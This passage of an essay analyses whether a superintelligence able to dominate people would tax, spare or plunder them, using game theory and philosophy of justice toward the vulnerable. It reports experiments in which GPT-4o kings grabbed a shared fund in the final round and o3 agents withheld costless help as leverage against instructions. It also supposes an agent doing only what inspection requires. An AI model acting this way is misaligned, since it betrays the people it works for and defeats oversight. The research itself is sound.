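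Leeson argues that villagers protected themselves by keeping little in stock. They collected rubber, wax and ivory only after a caravan had paid for them with goods such as cloth, tobacco and alcohol, and they used up those goods before the caravan could take them back. They then delivered what they owed over months or years. A caravan waiting for delivery wanted its debtors alive and well, so it had a reason to protect them from other caravans.

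Leeson relies mainly on the reports of about twenty European travellers. He finds few mentions of such credit before 1850, when the slave trade still mattered more, and many afterwards, when ivory, rubber and wax had become more important. This fits his explanation, because villagers could keep rubber from robbers by leaving it in the forest, but could not do the same with people. But hunting elephants and gathering rubber took a long time, so buyers might have had to pay in advance even if nobody had feared robbery.

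Villages whose wealth was mostly slaves and livestock remained exposed to theft. They charged visiting caravans a tribute, which patient traders paid and which helped make up for what impatient ones stole. Leeson also notes that a caravan with no competitors could have paid villagers barely more than they would get by producing only for themselves.

Refusing to produce a surplus protected villagers only because the caravans moved on. Travelling traders could not easily stand over villagers for months while they gathered rubber. A strong party that stayed could force people to work and then take what they produced.

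### When the strong party can do the work itself

Thompson's three conditions for the worst outcome omit a fourth, that the superintelligence gets at least as much after seizing everything as it would from the tax. He assumes throughout that *s* is smaller than *T*. But if the superintelligence can run the mines and use the land itself, its yearly income may fall only a little once people stop working.

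In the example, raising *s* from 1 to 3 raises the lowest δ at which the superintelligence prefers taxing from 0.67 to 0.86. If *s* is 5, δ would have to be at least 1.2. Since δ cannot exceed 1, no amount of patience is enough. The superintelligence does better by getting 10 now and 5 a year afterwards than by getting 4 a year from taxing.

At that point it is a dominant party in the strict sense. When *s* is 1, it is far stronger than people but still depends on their work. Thompson therefore gives good reason to think that overwhelming force alone does not make a party dominant, but he does not show that a party that no longer needs anyone would hold back.

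Patience can even weaken restraint, because a patient ruler has more to gain from replacing its subjects. Suppose a ruler collects 4 a year in tax and can spend 20 on machines that will be ready next year. It could then seize everything, gaining 10 that year, and collect 5 a year from the machines afterwards. Compared with taxing, it would gain 6 more next year and 1 more in every later year. At δ = 0.9 these extra gains are worth 13.5 today, which is less than the machines cost. At δ = 0.99 they are worth about 104, so the ruler builds the machines. It can keep taxing people peacefully until the machines are ready.

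Thompson briefly considers a self-sufficient superintelligence, which would have little reason to steal from people but might harm them as a side effect, for instance by polluting. He suggests that people could pay it to stop, following the economist Ronald Coase's argument that such a payment can benefit both sides when the harm exceeds the cost of preventing it. This works only if people have something that the superintelligence wants and cannot more easily take or make itself.

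### Trading with someone who is better at everything

Even a party that can do all the work itself may prefer to leave some of it to others. The economist David Ricardo explained why in the early nineteenth century with his theory of comparative advantage. Suppose that in one hour a superintelligence can refine 100 kilos of zinc or design 1,000 machine parts, while a person can refine one kilo or design one part. The superintelligence is better at both, but it gives up ten designs for each kilo it refines, while the person gives up only one. If the superintelligence trades the person five designs for each kilo of zinc, both gain.

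Thompson uses this argument to explain why a superintelligence would have anything to tax. Its computing power would have better uses than routine work, so it would leave that work to people. The economist Noah Smith makes a similar argument about wages, which *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI* summarises before disputing. Smith argues that something, such as chip production, will always limit the number of AIs, and that people can do the work the AIs are too busy to do. *AGI will not make labor worthless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that people differ enough from AIs to specialise and trade with them, and predicts that people who own AIs will spend some of their gains on things other people make.

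But gains from trade do not guarantee a wage that people can live on. In the example, a person who works for an hour saves the superintelligence 36 seconds, in which it could have made ten designs, so it would pay at most ten designs for that hour. If an hour's food, shelter and heating cost more than that, the person cannot survive on the wage, even though both sides gain from each exchange. The post that defends comparative advantage concedes that high wages are not certain. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that people still keep horses, largely for entertainment, but far fewer than before the car. No economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or a wage above any particular level.

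A commenter on *What about the horses* argues that the money needed to keep a human worker alive could instead pay for new AI systems that would do the job much better. If so, a chip shortage protects workers only as long as making more chips costs more than supporting the people who could do the work instead.

The theory also assumes that the parties have to trade. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, quotes Yudkowsky's reply that Europeans did not necessarily gain more by trading with Native Americans than by taking their land, because Native Americans' labour was not necessarily worth more than the land. In the same way, a superintelligence might get more out of the sunlight that falls on the Earth than people could produce with it. The post also argues that nobody has to pay people they can force to work or whose resources they can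 take.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Smith's argument is about what workers would earn in a market where people keep their property. A superintelligence that can ignore property rights compares what people produce with what it could produce from everything they use, including their land and food. Whether *s* is below *T* depends on that comparison, which comparative advantage does not settle.

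### How a self-interested ruler would treat its subjects

Even if people's work is worth preserving, the ruler has no reason to leave them free. Thompson accepts this and extends his argument to slavery. He writes that a patient superintelligence would be a "rational slave-owner" and would give people food, health care and education if that increased what it could extract from them over time. He sees this as protection against gratuitous cruelty.

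A dominant party's self-interest does not protect weaker people from profitable cruelty. If punishing slow workers raises output, the owner has a reason to punish them, and if replacing exhausted workers costs less than keeping them healthy, the owner has a reason to work them to death. Olson's rancher waters his cattle, but he also decides how many to keep and when to slaughter them. A ruler's interest is in total output, so it does not protect people who have no output to tax.

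### Sparing the weak in case someone stronger comes

Another argument for restraint applies even when the weak have nothing to offer. Suppose that one civilisation after another discovers a weaker one. Each can spare the weaker civilisation, which gives both 2, or plunder it, which gives the stronger one 3 and the weaker one 0. If all plunder, a civilisation in the middle gets 3 from the one below it and 0 from the one above, for a total of 3. If all spare, it gets 2 from each encounter, for a total of 4.

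The strong might be able to enforce this better outcome, though the weak cannot. Each party could spare anyone weaker who has spared those weaker still, and plunder anyone who has not. The stronger party loses nothing by carrying out this threat, because plundering brings it 3 instead of 2. A party then has a selfish reason to spare the weak, because someone stronger may plunder it if it does not.

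A dominant party that spares the weak gives up 1 now and may avoid losing 2 later. If restraint raises its chance of being spared in a later encounter by *p*, the expected saving is 2*p*, so restraint is worthwhile when *p* is at least 0.5. This requires someone stronger to turn up, follow the rule, and know or correctly predict how the party treated the weak. If each of these has an 80% chance given the ones before it, *p* is about 0.51, which is just enough. At 70% each, *p* is about 0.34 and the party does better by plundering. Delay also weakens the case, because with a discount factor δ of 0.99, being spared a hundred rounds from now is worth only 37% as much as being spared now.

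The argument looks stronger when leniency requires giving up very little. A superintelligence that could use the resources of many stars might leave the Earth to people with almost no sacrifice. If sparing them meant giving up only a millionth of what it might later lose, a one-in-a-million chance of being rewarded for leniency would be enough. With chances that small, however, it also has to consider stronger parties that would punish leniency, perhaps because they see any surviving civilisation as a future rival. But a rule of leniency would appeal to every party unsure of its own rank, which is some reason to think it more common than a rule of punishing leniency.

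A dominant party may find it hard to be sure that nobody is stronger. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, so a superintelligence from Earth could be a latecomer, and failing to see an older one would not prove that none exists. But civilisations may be so rare, or so far apart, that it never meets another, and it could become more confident of this as it explored. A party that is sure nobody is stronger has no selfish reason to spare anyone. If the party just below knows this, it expects to be plundered whatever it does, so it plunders too. The same reasoning continues down the ranks, much as two shops that know which day will be their last in competition undercut each other from the first day. This reasoning does not start if no party can ever be sure that it is the strongest.

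The parties must also share a rule, although they may never have communicated. Universal plunder is an equilibrium as well, because a party that spares the weak when nobody will reward it loses 1. Even parties that favour leniency may disagree about who deserves it. For example, superintelligences could spare one another but not anyone as weak as people. Defenders of the argument reply that if a superintelligence draws the line just below itself, a stronger one can draw it just above the first. The first therefore has a reason to want a rule without a cutoff, but it cannot choose the rule that others follow.

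People might not qualify for leniency in any case. The rule allows a strong party to plunder those who have plundered others, and people kill tens of billions of farm animals every year. If the rule counts animals as weaker parties, a superintelligence could treat people badly without losing its good standing, just as the leading eight norms let a donor refuse to help someone with a bad reputation.

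The strongest parties may also be the least likely to follow such a rule. A civilisation that takes everything it finds may grow faster than one that leaves something for others, so a stronger party may well have become strong by plundering. This objection is weaker if sparing others hardly slows growth.

Finally, the stronger party has to find out how an agent treated those weaker than itself. A civilisation that has been destroyed cannot report what happened, and the evidence may have disappeared long before anyone arrives. A much more capable party might instead work out how an agent treats the weak by examining how it makes decisions, like the programs that read each other's code before playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. A show of kindness would then not be enough, because leniency would have to be part of how the agent decides.

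Some versions of the argument apply even if the parties never meet. A superintelligence might reason that others elsewhere think as it does, so its own leniency is evidence that they are lenient too. Two similar AI systems might cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma on the same basis, but a human-built superintelligence may have little reason to expect an alien one to think as it does.

If a stronger party judges an agent by the results it sees, and the agent spares people only to pass that inspection, the agent has no reason to do more than the inspection requires. It might keep a small population alive on a reserve and take the rest of the planet.

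## Parties who can neither contribute nor retaliate

In *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among people but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist, however badly people provoked them. He thought that "the laws of humanity" would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing against their masters' will. In the *Enquiry*, Hume held that justice arises only from its usefulness, and people would gain nothing by respecting the property of creatures who could not retaliate.

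Hume compared this example with the European conquest of the Americas. He wrote that the Europeans' superiority had tempted them to imagine that they stood in the same relation to the native peoples, and that they had often abandoned both justice and humanity. Robert Sugden (2019), in *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, points out that Hume does not explain why their conduct was unjust as well as inhumane. Perhaps Hume thought the Europeans had misjudged their position, since Native Americans could both fight and trade. A strong party that wants to avoid duties of justice has a motive to underrate the people it might owe them to.

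### Whom mutual advantage leaves out

Justice as mutual advantage is the view that the rules of justice are those self-interested people would accept because everyone who keeps them gains. The philosopher Lina Eriksson (2024), in *Rättvisa som ömsesidig nytta* (Swedish for "justice as mutual advantage"), illustrates it with five people who grow tomatoes together. If an outsider who did none of the work asks for some tomatoes, many people would say that the growers can refuse without doing the outsider an injustice. Eriksson thinks this intuition is much weaker if the outsider wanted to help but could not, and has no other way to survive.

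The philosopher David Gauthier argues in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that rational people would make themselves disposed to keep fair bargains because they gain by it. He conceded that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities "fall beyond the pale of a morality tied to mutuality". Van Schoelandt's *Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* (2022) cites a commentator who adds children and future generations, because they offer today's able-bodied adults nothing those adults cannot get without an agreement. Gauthier advised readers who found such exclusions offensive to trust the theory rather than their intuitions.

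Martha Nussbaum argued in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that social contract theories confuse who chooses the rules with whom the rules are for. Someone with a severe disability may be unable to bargain over the rules but still need their protection. The general criticism, which philosophers call the vulnerability objection, is that people cannot lose their claim to justice merely because they are vulnerable, so a theory that denies them any claim is not a theory of justice.

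A vulnerable party, in the strict sense, can neither add to the joint gains nor harm those who exclude it. Eriksson (2022), in *Sharing with the vulnerable?*, explains why both abilities matter. Two musicians who disturb each other's practice can agree to take turns, and each then contributes by keeping quiet. Someone who cannot make noise cannot offer to keep quiet in return. Vulnerability is also a matter of degree, because few people can contribute nothing at all, and self-interested people consider whether someone adds more than they take out.

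Some philosophers reply that nearly everyone contributes if we define contribution broadly. Stephen Hawking did important physics despite his physical disability, and many disabled people could work if they had access to ramps or rehabilitation. But self-interested taxpayers would pay for a ramp only if its users contributed more than it cost. Disabled people may also give love and companionship, but this gives self-interested strangers no reason to support them. Support that depended on love and companionship would also leave a person's food dependent on whether a relative felt sufficiently loved.

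Obeying the law is another possible contribution. Other people would reward someone's obedience only if that person could otherwise do serious damage, so those least able to hurt anyone would get the least. A person who offers only to commit no crimes could at best expect the same in return, which does not help someone who cannot earn a living.

### The Provider-Recipient game

The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf took another approach in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable* (2011), which he developed in his book *Strategic Justice* (2019). In a system of mutual advantage, people who follow the rules benefit and people who break them lose those benefits. These conditions don't settle what happens to someone who can neither follow nor break the rules. To exclude them, a theorist has to add a requirement that only contributors receive a share. Vanderschraaf dropped this requirement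 and tried to show that self-interested people could still keep the rules.

He did so with the Provider-Recipient game, which members of a community play repeatedly without knowing when it will end. In each round, each member is randomly assigned a role and a partner, usually someone new.

| Role | What the member can do |
|---|---|
| Provider | Produce a good and decide how much of it to offer the partner |
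| Active recipient | Accept the offer, or refuse it and so destroy the whole good |
| Inactive recipient | Nothing except receive what the provider gives |

An active recipient can punish a low offer immediately, but others have to punish on behalf of an inactive one. Everyone starts out innocent, and a member who offers an innocent partner less than half becomes guilty. Providers should give half to innocent partners and nothing to guilty ones. Active recipients should accept any offer from an innocent provider and refuse every offer from a guilty one, however generous. As under simple standing, a provider who gives nothing to a guilty partner stays innocent.

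Suppose there are 100 members, and each round has 50 providers, 30 active recipients and 20 inactive ones. Keeping the whole good is worth 10 to a provider, and half of it is worth 7 to anyone, because the first half meets more urgent needs. Sharing therefore takes 3 from the provider and gives 7 to the recipient. If everyone is equally likely to get each role, their average payoffs per round are:

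| Rule | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Providers keep everything | 5 |
| Providers share with active recipients only | 6.2 |
| Providers share with everyone | 7 |

Sharing with everyone is best because it works like insurance. Members give up 3 when they have plenty and receive 7 when they would otherwise have nothing. If half the good were worth only 5, all three rules would give an average of 5 and nobody would have a reason to prefer one.

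A provider who meets an innocent inactive recipient can still gain 3 by keeping everything. But this makes the provider guilty. From then on, the provider receives nothing as a recipient, and active recipients destroy whatever the provider produces. The provider now gets 10 only when paired with an inactive recipient, which happens in 20% of rounds, for an average of 2 instead of 7. Cheating gains 3 once and loses 5 in every later round, so sharing is an equilibrium if

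3 ≤ 5δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 3/8.

Providers have a selfish reason to do their part in the punishment, because giving nothing to a guilty partner leaves them with 10 instead of 7. Active recipients may have no such reason. If a guilty provider offers half, a recipient who refuses would give up 7, and under the rule as Eriksson describes it, accepting would not make the recipient guilty, so a selfish recipient would accept. Sharing can still last if members are more patient. Even if active recipients accepted every offer, however small, a guilty member would average no more than 5, because nobody would give them anything when they needed it. Sharing would then be an equilibrium if δ were at least 0.6.

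### When others can tell who will stay inactive

In this example, everyone is inactive a fifth of the time. Vanderschraaf also meant the inactive recipients to represent people who are vulnerable all their lives. Eriksson objects that the selfish reason to share with such people disappears once others can identify them.

Suppose that ten of the 20 inactive recipients are the same people in every round, and the other 90 members take turns in the remaining roles. The averages for those 90 are now:

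| Rule | Average payoff of the other 90 |
|---|---|
| Share with active recipients only | 6.89 |
| Share with everyone | 7 |
| Share with everyone except the ten | 7.33 |

If providers cannot tell who will recover, they do better by sharing with everyone than by sharing only with active recipients. This holds when ten members never recover, but with 12 or more, the others would prefer to share only with active recipients. If providers can recognise the ten who will never recover, they do best by continuing to insure one another and giving those ten nothing.

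With these figures, sharing with everyone and excluding the ten are both equilibria if δ is at least 0.39. Vanderschraaf is therefore right that selfish people could keep a rule that includes the permanently inactive. Under that rule, a provider who neglects one of the ten becomes guilty and ends up worse off. But all 90 would gain if they stopped treating such neglect as an offence, and they could make the change together if they could agree on it and announce it. Ali and Liu's work on coalitions raised the same difficulty for agreements that a group wants to break, even though no individual wants to break them alone.

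Eriksson objects that Vanderschraaf does not explain why selfish people would set up a system that punishes them for neglecting the permanently vulnerable. A suitable punishment can sustain almost any behaviour, as the folk theorem suggests, so the fact that one would work here is not a reason to adopt it.

Vanderschraaf considered members in unequal positions, including a person who meets only inactive recipients when providing and so bears the burden of inclusion as often as anyone could. With the payoffs used here, a member who is a provider whenever active still gains from sharing with everyone if that member is inactive more than 30% of the time. Eriksson gives Vanderschraaf's own threshold as 29.29%. She replies that the vulnerability objection instead concerns whether people who are mostly active would share with someone whose inactive time approaches 100%.

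Selfish people might keep sharing with a permanent non-contributor if they could not identify that person, or if exclusion cost more than it saved. In her later paper, Eriksson finds neither reason convincing. Severe disabilities are often easy to see, and a government could save money by abolishing programmes that exist only for disabled people. These reasons may still protect people whose conditions are hidden or whose prospects are uncertain, but better diagnosis would weaken that protection because others would learn sooner who will never recover.

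Eriksson thinks the argument may work better as an explanation of why people feel they should share. During human evolution, keeping track of who was permanently disabled and who was merely injured may not have been worth the effort, so people may have evolved a general tendency to help, which could extend to those who never repay the help. This explanation would not give someone without the tendency a reason to share.

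### Obligations of humanity

Vanderschraaf's game builds on an earlier one by Sugden, who modelled a custom in some British working-class communities before the welfare state. When a worker fell ill, the others took up a collection. In Sugden's game, workers who refuse to contribute lose their good standing and receive nothing if they fall ill, but they regain their standing by contributing the next time they should. Sugden represents Vanderschraaf's idea by adding a few people who can never contribute but always remain in good standing. He agrees that everyone may have a selfish reason to follow such a rule once the others do.

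However, he denies that this makes the relationship between the two groups mutually advantageous. He tests this by imagining the custom growing out of agreements between pairs, such as Hume's two farmers. Someone who could give help would have no selfish reason to make such an agreement with someone who never could. In the numerical example, a provider always paired with the same inactive person would lose 3 every time and get nothing back.

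The rule as a whole can still benefit everyone. If all providers kept everything, the 90 would average 5.56. They get 7 when they also share with the permanently inactive, though they would prefer the 7.33 they get under a rule that leaves the ten out. Vanderschraaf can call the rule mutually advantageous by comparing it with having no rule, while Eriksson compares it with the rule that leaves the ten out. Her comparison is more relevant if self-interested people are choosing between the rules.

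Sugden thinks it matters less whether the vulnerable have a claim of *justice*. As he reads Hume's *Treatise*, the duties of justice are a particular set of rules about property and promises, which people first adopt out of self-interest. Other duties come directly from natural sympathy and can be just as strict. A father who neglects his child may deserve as much blame as a man who does not repay a debt. In Hume's time, such help did not come only from private charity, because the law required every British parish to support its destitute inhabitants out of local property taxes.

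Sugden suggests two ways that mutual aid for sick workers could come to include people who can never contribute. Members might stretch the rule "everyone who is not sick should contribute" into "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". Or they might find it inhumane to deny such important help to people who, through no fault of their own, cannot meet the entry requirements. Once the wider rule exists, self-interest can help sustain it. Sugden sees no need to show that it is also a rule of justice.

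Eriksson thinks the label matters because people who can demand resources as a matter of justice are in a stronger position than people who have to appeal to others' kindness, which is seldom enough to secure a decent life for everyone who needs help. The parish relief Sugden describes shows that a duty of humanity can have the force of law. But voters or rulers must have some sympathy or another reason to pass such laws. An agent whose payoff gives no weight to others' welfare would feel no duty of humanity, so that duty would not protect the creatures in Hume's example.

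### Possibility, guarantee and likelihood

Van Schoelandt separates three objections that critics often combine: that justice as mutual advantage cannot protect the vulnerable, that it might not, and that it probably would not. He thinks Vanderschraaf's game refutes the first, because one example of selfish people protecting the vulnerable is enough to show that it is possible.

The game does not guarantee protection for the vulnerable, and Van Schoelandt accepts that no theory of this kind can. Its defenders have to argue that a guarantee is too much to ask. Critics can reply that justice requires equal basic concern for everyone in all relevant situations, so a game in which the vulnerable sometimes get a share does not address their objection. This reply is strong against a theory of what people owe one another, but weaker against one that only explains how actual rules arise, since actual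 rules often fail to protect people.

The strength of any remaining objection that protection is unlikely depends on the circumstances. Van Schoelandt suggests studying what makes inclusion more likely and what makes people vulnerable. A society that builds wheelchair ramps has fewer people who cannot contribute, so the number of permanently inactive members isn't fixed.

Van Schoelandt sets aside the further worry that the vulnerable might receive help for the wrong reason. In the Provider-Recipient game, a selfish provider shares with a permanently inactive partner only to avoid punishment by the other members. If those members cancelled the rule, the provider would have no reason to share. Some philosophers would object to this arrangement even if the rule lasted forever, because they think vulnerable people have their own claim to help.

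Vanderschraaf concluded that the more serious danger is that justice as mutual advantage may include too much. Once recipients do not have to contribute, the rules could extend to embryos and some nonhuman animals, because a community in the game can treat anything that can benefit as an innocent recipient. For the same reason, self-interest alone does not determine which recipients a community will include.

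### Uncertain roles and willing punishers

Inactive members of the game get their share because the others may one day be inactive too, and because third parties punish anyone who neglects them. Either protection can fail without the other failing.

People who are asleep can neither contribute nor retaliate, but no society suspends their rights. Justice as mutual advantage easily explains this, since everyone sleeps and expects to wake up. Healthy workers likewise have a selfish reason to support rules that will help them when they are ill or old. They also gain from a rule that makes insurers pay people who can no longer work.

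This kind of uncertainty does not cover disabilities that people have from birth. A healthy adult may fear a disabling accident but knows that they were not born disabled. A selfish adult could therefore support help for accident victims and refuse it to people who have never been able to work. Adults also know that they will never be children again or become farm animals, although they may help children whose work they expect to need later.

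Punishment by third parties can protect the vulnerable even from someone who never expects to be inactive. Suppose a strong member is a provider in 90% of rounds and an active recipient in the rest, and, as before, 40% of the recipients this member meets are inactive. Sharing with everyone gives the strong member 7 per round. If third parties can destroy a guilty provider's goods, the member would average 3.6 per round after cheating, so the threat deters cheating if δ is at least 0.47.

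The game gives every active recipient the power to destroy what a provider has made. If the others could only withhold their own goods, the strong member would average 9 after cheating, more than the 7 from sharing, and so would be a dominant party. With these payoffs, any member who is a provider at least 70% of the time and whose goods nobody can destroy is a dominant party.

As with reputation, third parties also have to hear of the mistreatment and think it wrong. Vanderschraaf's players know who is guilty, but a person who cannot speak may be unable to report it. The self-interested members who punish neglect also have no interest of their own in protecting the permanently inactive. They follow the rule because it benefits them, and they would do better under a rule that excluded those people.

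If someone has been severely disabled from birth and depends on a carer whom nobody checks on, the carer's self-interest may not protect them. The carer knows that the two of them will never change places, and the neighbours never learn how the carer behaves.

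## What real concern for others would add

Someone who cared about the disabled person would treat them well even if the neighbours never found out. Treating others well is usually in a person's own interest, so we can learn little about people's motives from most of their dealings. Self-interest and concern lead to different acts when nobody will find out, when no rounds remain, or when nobody can retaliate. Philosophers have long used such cases to ask why anyone should be just.

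### The ring, the Foole and the knave

In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd who finds a ring that can make him invisible. He seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne. Glaucon claims that a just man with such a ring would end up acting like an unjust one. If he didn't, people would privately think him an idiot, though they would praise him in public for fear of becoming victims themselves.

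Glaucon suggests testing whether someone values justice for itself by taking away all the rewards it brings. He asks us to imagine a just man whom everyone believes to be wicked until the day he dies. Perrault and Wilder's test for generosity in language models uses the same idea by varying whether the recipient will learn of a gift.

In *Of Other Laws of Nature*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, Hobbes has a character he calls the Foole argue that it is reasonable to break an agreement whenever one gains by it, especially if the gain is large enough to put one beyond other people's power. His main example is seizing a kingdom. Hobbes replies that nobody can survive a state of war without allies. A man who thinks it reasonable to deceive those who help him can find allies only if they misjudge him, and he can't count on that. If he gets away with it, he was lucky rather than wise. A usurper also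 teaches others to overthrow him in the same way.

The risk of losing allies gives most people a good reason to keep most agreements. That reason is weaker when the Foole is very unlikely to be caught, and it fails if he will no longer need allies once he has succeeded. Hobbes denies that anyone could reasonably expect to reach that position, so his reply depends on people being close enough in strength that everyone needs allies.

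Hume's version of the character, the "sensible knave" in the *Conclusion* of his *Enquiry*, is more careful. He is honest as a general rule but cheats when it is safe. For example, if he would lose twenty times as much by being caught as he gains by cheating, he cheats only when the chance of being caught is below 5%. Hume points out that knaves who plan to cheat in moderation often give in to a larger temptation and lose their reputations. This gives people with poor self-control a selfish reason to be honest all the time, but it gives no such reason to an agent that judges risks accurately.

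Hume adds that even a successful knave gives up his peace of mind and the satisfaction of looking back on his own conduct. But only someone who already dislikes cheating would miss these things, and Hume admits that he would find it hard to convince anyone else. GPT-4o's kings in Borah's experiment behaved much like the knave. They preserved the shared fund until the last round and then took far more.

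### How much concern would replace punishment

A party that gives the other's payoff a weight of one half or more gains nothing by defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma, even if there is no next round and nobody is watching. A smaller weight can do part of the work and leave the rest to punishment. Suppose A gives B's payoff a weight of *w*, and B plays grim trigger. By A's reckoning, mutual cooperation is worth 2 + 2*w* per round and defecting on B is worth 3. After that, A gets its punishment payoff *p* and B gets 1, which A counts as *p* + *w*. A therefore cooperates if

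δ ≥ (1 − 2*w*)/(3 − *p* − *w*).

| A's weight on B's payoff | Lowest δ if *p* = 1 | Lowest δ if *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | none |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.89 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.67 |
| 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The last column describes the farmer whose machine lets him do without his neighbour. If he is purely self-interested, he won't keep cooperating, however long the future is. If he gives his neighbour's welfare a weight of only 0.1, he cooperates as long as he is patient, because he minds a little that his neighbour would be worse off in every later year if he stopped.

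When the other party can neither help nor retaliate, cooperation depends entirely on concern for that party. In the Provider-Recipient game, sharing lowered the provider's payoff by 3 and raised the recipient's by 7. A provider that weighted the recipient's payoff at least 3/7 as much as its own would share with a permanently inactive recipient, even if no third party ever heard about it.

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, offer a related measure. They add to each player's payoff a multiple, α, of the total payoff of all players. A game's selfishness level is the smallest α at which an outcome with the highest possible total becomes an equilibrium. Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, give a formula for two-player dilemmas. If *T* is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, *R* is the payoff for mutual cooperation,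 and cooperating with a defector pays 0, the level is

(*T* − *R*)/(2*R* − *T*) = (3 − 2)/(4 − 3) = 1.

The total includes the player's own payoff, so at α = 1 each player counts its own payoff twice and the other's once. This is the same as giving the other's payoff half the weight of its own.

The weight players need to place on others' payoffs can be much smaller when one act helps many people. If each of ten players can pay 1 to give every other player 2, Apt and Schäfer's formula gives a selfishness level of 1/17, or a weight of 1/18 on each other player's payoff. In the public goods game from *CoopEval*, where the pot grows by half, three players each need a weight of one half. In a very large group, the required weight approaches two thirds, because contributors get back almost none of what they put in.

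In some games, no finite level of concern for others is enough. Suppose people fish a shared lake at the rate that gives them the highest total payoff. If one of them takes slightly more, the total hardly changes, but some of it moves from the others to that person. Anyone who cares even slightly more about themselves than about the others will therefore overfish a little.

Players may care about each other enough to make mutual cooperation an equilibrium while mutual defection remains one too. If mutual defection paid 1.5 instead of 1, a player who gave the other's payoff half the weight of its own would be indifferent when facing a cooperator. Against a defector, it would still prefer to defect, because it would value defecting at 2.25 and cooperating at 1.5. Roesch and colleagues point out that the dilemma then becomes a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is worthwhile only if the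 other player cooperates too. Two players who care about each other could still defect because each expects the other to. To rule that out in this example, each would have to care about the other as much as about itself.

Self-interested agents can imitate concern by agreeing to share what they earn. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) measures how much of its own reward each agent can keep while still preferring to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, each agent can keep up to two thirds, since giving away the remaining third has the same effect as weighting the other agent's reward half as much as its own. But this imitation of concern lasts only as long as someone enforces the agreement.

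Designers of AI systems can instead build concern for others into the training rewards. Roesch and colleagues did this with simulated agents that harvest apples from a shared orchard. Adding 100 times the group's total reward to each agent's own noticeably improved the group's results in two such games, averaged over five runs. At that setting the agents cared about one another almost as much as about themselves, so the experiment does not show whether modest concern would have been enough.

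### Evidence that people have such motives

In an experiment published in 2002, Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter put 240 students into groups of four. Each student had 20 units of money and could invest any of it in a group project. Each unit invested returned 0.4 to every member, so the investor lost 0.6 and the other three gained 1.2 between them. After seeing what the others had invested, students could pay 1 unit to take 3 from someone else. The groups changed after every round so that no two students met twice.

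In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, a purely self-interested student would never have paid to punish anyone, because the benefit went to other groups. Yet 84% of the students punished at least once, mostly targeting people who had invested less than average, and students invested much more when punishment was possible. They may not have punished out of concern for others, however. The researchers found that free-riders made people angry, and an angry person can pay to hurt a free-rider without caring about the strangers who benefit.

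Dictator games test generosity more directly. One person decides how to divide some money with a stranger who has no say. Christoph Engel combined the results of more than a hundred such experiments in 2011 and found that people gave away about 28% on average, while more than a third gave nothing. The results also depend on what the experimenter seems to expect. In 2007 John List reported that far fewer people gave anything when they could also take money from the other person. Some people may therefore give to avoid looking mean.

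Sceptics object that people bring habits into the laboratory from ordinary life, where they usually meet the same people again and others hear how they behaved. Cooperation in one-shot games does tend to fall as players gain experience, which suggests that some misjudge the situation at first. But experienced players respond strongly to the chance of another round, so they can tell a long relationship from a short one.

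A habit can also be a real motive. Someone may be furious with a cheat they will never see again because anger benefited them in the past, but they are not calculating what it will bring them now. Whether they would use Gyges's ring to cheat unseen depends on how strong the feeling is and how long it would last without its old rewards. Experiments of an hour or two cannot show how long it would last.

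### Language models that withhold free help

If helping requires no sacrifice, even the slightest concern is reason enough to help. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested whether language models would help under that condition. Ten agents, all copies of the same model, held different pieces of information, and each always had two tasks that required four pieces each. An agent could send a piece to another agent at no cost and still keep it. Only the agent that finished a task earned money for it, but the researchers told all the agents to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

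A group that played perfectly would finish 204 tasks in twenty rounds. The researchers also ran two other versions to separate unwillingness to help from incompetence. In one, software made all the requests, so the agents mainly had to decide whether to send what others needed. In the other, software answered every request, and the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their work. The table shows each model's output as a share of perfect play.

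| | Agents do everything | Software makes the requests | Software answers the requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5 mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

General ability did not predict the results across these eight models. OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when software shared information on its behalf but very badly when it had to share the information itself. In 39% of its private notes, o3 wrote about withholding information or using it as leverage, and one agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote this way.

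Yadav and colleagues conclude that several capable models deliberately withhold help although they gain nothing by it. An agent does gain nothing by withholding any single piece of information, but if it will need others' information later, it may hope to trade its own for it. The o3 agents may therefore have been attempting direct reciprocity, and doing it badly. Either way, they were not following their instructions to pursue the group's total.

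The figures for o3-mini are harder to interpret. It answered 95% of requests when agents did everything themselves, but its output fell sharply when software made the requests. The large number of automatic requests may have confused it, so that version of the experiment may not test willingness alone.

o3's output nearly tripled when it received a bonus of a tenth of a task's value for each piece it sent, because sharing was now in its own interest. Spelling out the best procedure raised output by 83%, which suggests that some of the withholding came from a poor grasp of what cooperation required. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may behave differently.

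### Choosing to be trustworthy

A self-interested agent might gain by coming to care about others, since people prefer to deal with those who care. Hume imagined a man who could choose his own desires, and argued that he would choose benevolence because it is pleasant to feel and wins other people's goodwill. Hume thought most people would like to be generous but do not feel generous.

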